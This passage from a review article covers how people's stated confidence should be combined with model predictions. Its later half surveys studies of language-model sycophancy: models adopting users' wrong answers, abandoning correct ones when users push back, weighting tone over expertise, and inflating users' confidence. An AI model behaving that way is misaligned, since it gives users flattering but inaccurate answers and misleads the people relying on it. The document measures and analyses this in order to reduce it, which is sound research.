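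| Third | 85.0% | 84.4% | 82.3% | 80.5% |
| Highest | 74.8% | 73.8% | 70.1% | 67.4% |

Using the person's confidence added 0.4 to 1.0 points when the network's confidence was available, and up to 2.7 points when it wasn't. These gains are small, but they required only one extra click per picture. The researchers used the same settings for every person, so correcting each person's confidence separately might have increased the gains.

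*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler method, based on logistic regression, that ran in seconds. The Bayesian method of Steyvers and colleagues would have taken 12 to 13 days. On the same distorted photographs, ignoring confidence made no difference to teams that included a person. The benefit that Steyvers and colleagues found is small enough that a comparison of fewer results could miss it.

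Confidence mattered more on a harder task, in which 171 neuroscientists and three language models had to tell real study results from altered ones. The language models did better, but adding a neuroscientist still improved every team of models. When Yáñez and colleagues ignored confidence, this improvement was no longer reliable.

The three models came from the 2023 Llama 2 family, and the best models are now far stronger. Steyvers and colleagues found that a person paired with a network did better than two people or two networks only when the person and the network were similarly accurate. Yáñez and colleagues likewise note that a teammate who is never wrong doesn't need a team. As models improve, people's confidence may be useful mainly where people have knowledge the model lacks.

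### When to ask, and when to hand over

People can't check all 112 features of every bird, so the system has to choose which ones to ask about. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) proposed asking about the features whose predictions are most uncertain, or those that most influence the model's answer. The first rule depends on reliable uncertainty estimates. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) shows examples in which one type of model assigned low uncertainty to features that were plainly unclear in the picture. Neither rule accounts for whether the person can answer. If a branch hides the bird's belly, the model's prediction of its color may be very uncertain, but the person can't see the color either.

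A better rule is to hand a question to the person when they are more likely than the model to be right. If the model's confidence is 70% and the person is right on 85% of similar cases, the person should answer. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that this requires information about where the person does better, which is sometimes unavailable to the system. Say a doctor is right 95% of the time with patients they know and 55% of the time with strangers, and sees equal numbers of each. If the system can't tell these groups apart, it can only use the doctor's 75% average, so a model that is right 80% of the time never hands over a case. If the doctor took only the patients they knew and the model took the rest, overall accuracy would rise to 87.5%. The person's stated confidence could supply this information if the system collects it before choosing who answers.

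Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models to decide whether to ask a person about each feature and about the final answer. A setting controls the penalty for asking. On artificial data, raising the penalty from 0.05 to 0.15 increased the share of final answers that came from the model rather than a person from 30% to 83%. For the bird photographs, they used the three-word marks to simulate fallible people. Models that could ask these simulated people about features were no more accurate than models that could hand over only the final answer. Asking about features seems worthwhile only if people are clearly better than the model at recognizing them.

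In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure whether asking people to check features saves work. They take the share of cases that the model completes at a required accuracy and subtract the average share of features that people had to check. A model that completes 60% of its cases after people check an average of 2 out of 27 features saves 0.60 − 0.07 = 53% of the work. The calculation treats every feature as taking the same effort to check, unless the developer specifies otherwise.

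### What a recalibration tool would contain

Nothing described above is a complete tool for people who are unsure of their corrections, but most of the parts exist separately.

| Part | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| An input for doubt | Word scales, typed probabilities and draggable bars | Using them for live corrections, where Bogani and colleagues offered only on and off |
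| A confidence map for each person | Methods for fitting one to answers that someone can check | Updating it from a few outcomes during use, which Collins and colleagues suggest |
| A combination rule | Multiplied odds and fitted weights, tested on recorded answers | Using the rule inside a concept-based model instead of overwriting |
| A rule for when to ask or hand over | Trained rules, tested mainly with simulated people | A rule that takes the person's stated confidence into account |
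| A test that stating doubt helps | Comparisons on recorded answers, such as that of Chatterjee and colleagues | A trial with people correcting a model in real time |

Suppose the radiologist enters an 80% chance that a lesion is present. A lesion was present in 26 of the 40 earlier cases where the radiologist said 80%, so the map lowers the estimate to 65%. The combination rule combines this with the model's 60%, and the second step recalculates the chance of disease. If the result is still too uncertain to act on, the tool prompts the radiologist about another feature or hands over the case. If a later CT scan confirms the lesion, the record becomes 27 out of 41, or 66%.

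The map has to be built carefully, because outcomes are rarely available for every case. If only patients with suspicious X-rays get a CT scan, the tool learns little about the lesions the radiologist thought unlikely. Scanning a random sample of the other patients would solve this, where it is ethical and affordable. The tool also has to distinguish real corrections from other entries. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), only about half of the experts' changes corrected an error. The rest adjusted other features, some perhaps to explore how the model works. A separate "what if" mode would keep such experiments out of a person's record.

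The final test should use the same people and cases, and change only how the tool treats their doubt. Developers can record each correction once, then run the model three times, with the correction treated as certain, as 80% likely (the stated confidence) and as 65% likely (the mapped confidence). They should compare the runs on accuracy and a proper scoring rule such as cross-entropy. Another run should shuffle the stated confidences among the cases, because softer values might improve the scores, as label smoothing does, even if they carry no information about the particular case. Chatterjee and colleagues ran a similar check using a model's confidence in features of photographed scenes. Matching each confidence to its own feature gave scores 14 to 20 points higher than mismatching them. People's doubt may have a much smaller effect. In the photograph study, it added at most one percentage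 point when the network's confidence was available, and the test may need thousands of cases to detect an effect that small.

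## Responding to users who say they are unsure

People chatting with a language model often volunteer that they are unsure. A user who writes "I think it's B, but I'm not sure" gives an answer and a hint about how much to trust it. Many models treat such a remark much like a firm opinion, and most attempts to fix this teach them to ignore tentative and firm opinions alike.

### How far the answer should move

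Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and the model gives A a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The user answers B but says they are unsure. If users who hedge this way are right 60% of the time, their answer gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for B. Combining the two estimates by their odds, as in the previous section, gives 4 / 1.5 ≈ 2.7 to 1 for A.

| What the user writes | How often such users are right | Model's new probability for A |
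|---|---|---|
| "I think it's B, but I'm not sure" | 60% | 73% |
| "I'm sure it's B" | 90% | 31% |
| "I usually get these wrong, but I think it's B" | 20% | 94% |

The model should therefore still answer A, but a little less confidently, when the user hedges, and switch to B when the user is sure. With two possible answers, it should switch only when the user is more likely to be right than the model is.

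This calculation assumes that the user's and the model's mistakes are independent given the right answer. It fails if the questions that mislead the model also mislead users, because 60% is then too high an estimate of how often users are right when the model is wrong. The percentages are also invented, so developers would have to measure the real ones, as they would for an annotator's "probably".

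With four options, the same hedged answer is stronger evidence, because a wrong guess could have been any of three answers. If the model splits its remaining probability evenly among the other options, and users who are wrong are equally likely to pick any wrong answer, the probability of A falls from 80% to 65%.

### Early tests of a hedged opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users regardless of the evidence. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested how five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, responded to a hedged wrong answer: "I think the answer is [incorrect answer], but I'm really not sure". The suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2 and the smallest in GPT-4.

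Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable in such a test because the planted answer is always wrong, and even a model that gave hedged opinions exactly the right weight would sometimes follow one. Sharma and colleagues also used only one level of certainty, so the test can't show whether a firmer opinion would have had a larger effect.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" traced sycophancy partly to human feedback. In 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response the annotator preferred, although annotators also favored truthful responses. A reward model trained on such comparisons learns both preferences.

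### Degree of doubt or presence of an opinion

Later experiments varied how confidently a claim was stated. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and turned each into statements, beliefs ("I believe...") and convictions ("I am convinced..."). Two language models graded responses from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, and the other forms scored 24 percentage points higher on average.

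The estimated effect on sycophancy was −2.93 for questions, −0.14 for plain statements, 0.72 for beliefs and 0.82 for convictions. The paper describes this as a steady rise with certainty, but the effect barely rises from beliefs to convictions. "I believe" also produced more sycophancy than a plain statement, even though it can sound less certain. Both results suggest that the models responded mainly to the user having a personal opinion.

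*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested six models with users who expressed low, medium or high certainty, from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain". It measured how much more often a model gave an answer when the user leaned toward it than when the user leaned away. For plain statements about who was at fault in a personal conflict, Mistral Large 3 gave the suggested verdict about 3.5 times as often at low certainty and 5 times as often at high certainty, so most of the effect was present even when the user hedged.

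Other wordings gave different patterns. When the suggestion was phrased as a command, Llama 4 Scout's ratio rose from about 2 to 68 on a task of choosing the better of two answers. On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the positions of users who were highly certain. The debate questions had no agreed answers, so the results on them show how far users moved the models but can't establish whether that was the right amount.

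Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions with known answers and measured how much a user's suggestion changed the log-odds between the right answer and the suggested one. They tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant. Firmer claims generally shifted the models more, and "I insist the answer is B" had the largest effect.

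The neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between a third and three quarters of the effect of "I insist", so part of the apparent deference to an opinion is a response to seeing the letter. The models also moved toward an answer from a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time", even though such a person's answer is evidence against that option.

The clearest evidence that models defer to a source in proportion to its reliability comes from tests that state the reliability as a number instead of implying it through tone. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude 5 models (Opus and Sonnet) what percentage of earlier questions a source had answered correctly. The models followed the source's wrong answers more often as this percentage rose. They also followed users'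 false claims about equally often whether or not they were told that only an independent grader would see the response, so trying to please the user doesn't seem to explain the effect.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) reports a small check on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, in which changing "think" to "pretty sure" raised the total shift from 0.48 to 1.11. So models can respond to the degree of certainty, but much of the effect often comes from the user stating any opinion at all. In the benchmark above, the sure user should shift the log-odds more than five times as far as the user who hedges (2.20 against 0.41).

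### How much current models move

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how much the belief a model expresses changes with the belief its user expresses. It tests 18 models on about 11,000 prompts covering 349 factual claims, in which users seem to believe the claim to varying degrees. Other language models estimated the belief expressed in each prompt and each response. The score is 100 times the slope of a line fitted to the model's log-odds against the user's, so at a score of 20, the model's log-odds change a fifth as much as the user's.

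The table shows what the scores mean when a model that would express 50% belief to a neutral user responds to one who seems 90% sure.

| Model | Score in conversation | Expressed belief | Score under instructions | Expressed belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 51% | 19 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 54% | 18 | 60% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 59% | 65 | 81% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 65% | 70 | 82% |

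In the instructions setting, the user takes the claim for granted while assigning a task, such as writing a health notice. Every model accepted more claims in this setting, even though Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where accuracy clearly mattered. A fitted line can't show whether the response is proportional or jumps as soon as the user takes a side.

A score of zero is ideal only if the user knows nothing that the model doesn't, and Botas and colleagues chose claims and prompts to make this likely. If the user's 90% confidence were calibrated and based on independent evidence, the ideal score would be 100. A model can therefore do well on this test and still give too little weight to what someone says about their own symptoms.

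The model's own certainty should also affect its response, and sometimes it does. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that models gave in to users more often when the models themselves were unsure, by 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.4, the increase was about 16 points on business and economics questions.

This protection can fail once a model has given an answer. In Yao and colleagues' tests, trained assistants adopted a wrong answer on 12% to 52% of questions when the user included "I think the answer is B" with the question, and on 61% to 100% when the user said it in reply to the model's answer. All three assistant versions of OLMo-2 gave up every one of their firmest answers. Qwen2.5 kept about three quarters of its firmest answers, so this isn't inevitable.

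### Prompts and training

Telling a model not to be sycophantic helps somewhat. Dubois and colleagues got better results by having the model first turn the user's claim into a question, and even better results when a separate model rewrote the claim. Bhalla and Gligorić asked models to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. With confident users, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02.

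These methods also remove useful information. Once "I'm sure it's B" and "I think it's B, but I'm not sure" have both become "Is it B?", the model can't respond to them differently. That does little harm on a debate question, but it is a poor way to treat a user who has seen the evidence firsthand.

Early training methods had the same aim. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) trained models on artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the right answer. The training worked best after the researchers removed claims that the model couldn't judge for itself, but a user's opinion may be most valuable on those claims.

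Training a model to resist users' objections can also make it resist good evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train four open models to keep correct answers when users objected. On a fact-checking dataset, this made Llama 3.1 give in 32.9 points less often, but it also made the model 53.7 points less likely to correct a wrong answer after reading a reference note. Training the model to do both kept most of the first gain (26.4 points) and avoided the second loss. Across all four models and four datasets, however, the two skills failed to improve together in 7 of 16 cases.

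Shapira and colleagues found a similar link in newer models. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from reliable sources, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct, so a lower rate is not always better. Prompts against sycophancy lowered both rates.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, used reinforcement learning to try to separate the two behaviors. They rewarded the model separately for resisting pressure, following the supplied evidence, staying consistent, not agreeing too readily and being correct. On Sharma and colleagues' tests, the effect of suggesting an answer fell by up to 17 points.

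Atwell and colleagues used Bayes' rule as the training target. They asked a model for its initial belief in a claim and for how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or false, then calculated what it should believe after seeing the evidence. One method trained the model on its own most consistent estimates, and another used DPO to favor the more consistent of two estimates. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, DPO reduced the shift toward the user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.70 in log-odds. Training on the most consistent estimates reduced it to 0.78, but when the researchers averaged several answers per question, this method increased the shift from 0.51 to 0.77.

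Their target leaves out the user's opinion, so it rewards the same answer whether the user is silent, hesitant or certain. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts the Bayesian truth serum to a model's sampled answers. It likewise defines an honest response as one that gives the model's own view, whatever the user thinks.

A more proportionate method would train the model on questions with known answers, using simulated users who are right 60% of the time when they hedge and 90% of the time when they sound confident. Cross-entropy on the right answers would then push the model toward the benchmark's 73% and 31%, just as it pushes a classifier toward the frequencies of its labels. The simulated users would have to be as accurate as real ones, or the model would learn to give users' claims the wrong weight.

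### Chat feedback as training data

Developers can also train models on how users react to responses. A thumbs-up shows the user was satisfied, which may mean only that the model agreed with them. A correction such as "No, it was 1952" is more useful because it gives an alternative that someone can check. A hesitant complaint such as "Hmm, is that right?" suggests a possible error but doesn't identify it.

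Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and users question 40% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. In 1,000 answers, they question 40 wrong ones and 45 right ones. A questioned answer therefore has a 47% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for all answers, so a user's doubt is a strong reason to check. But if the model were trained to retract every answer that users question, more than half of the answers it retracted would be correct.

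*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback followed an unsatisfying answer. Training on this feedback improved results on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, but not on a harder benchmark. When a strong model used the complaint to revise a weak model's answer, the result was not necessarily better than when the strong model answered from scratch. A complaint can also concern an earlier response, or reflect one person's taste for shorter answers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues more optimistically that users notice things language models miss.

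Feedback also stops being independent once the model has influenced the user. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Of those who saw random examples that fit the rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the share among those helped by a GPT model with its default behavior. The model's help also inflated users' confidence. If such a user later says "I'm sure", treating this as new evidence would count the model's own agreement twice.

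### When confidence and knowledge differ

The benchmark treats everyone who sounds sure as equally reliable. But how sure people sound also depends on their personality, culture and fluency in the language, so critics can object that a model relying on stated certainty will serve confident users better.

The arithmetic supports only part of this objection. Suppose the model answers two-option questions correctly 80% of the time. Suppose also that it keeps its own answer when a user hedges and adopts the user's answer when they sound sure.

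| User | Accuracy alone | Final accuracy if they hedge | Final accuracy if they sound sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Beginner | 55% | 80% | 55% |

A model that defers to users who sound sure gives worse answers to both cautious experts and confident beginners, because it discounts what the experts know and accepts the beginners' mistakes. Sounding sure helps only users who know more than the model, and as models improve, there will be fewer questions on which users do.

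Some baseball fans consistently spread their probabilities more widely than others, and HelpSteer3 annotators hedged more in languages other than English. These findings suggest that people differ in how readily they express uncertainty, though the reasons are unclear.

Evidence also suggests that models give tone too much weight relative to knowledge. In Yao and colleagues' tests, a user's insistence moved models more than a statement from a professor specializing in the topic. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and that calling the user a beginner or an advanced learner changed a model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4%.

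These experiments all vary the wording of an invented user's message rather than compare real groups of users, so they can't show whether women, second-language speakers or people from a particular culture get worse answers. Botas and colleagues tested only English and warn that sycophancy may be greater in other languages.

A system that knows how often a user has been right on similar questions could rely on that record instead of tone, but most chatbots don't have one. They can still ask why the user believes their answer, since they can check a reason however timidly the user gives it. Phrasing may still affect how they treat that reason. When Ma and colleagues introduced the same facts with "I think" instead of labeling them a reference note, the four models corrected their mistakes 7 to 15 points less often. Part of that drop may be justified caution about a user's unsourced claim,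 but it also penalizes people who present good evidence modestly.
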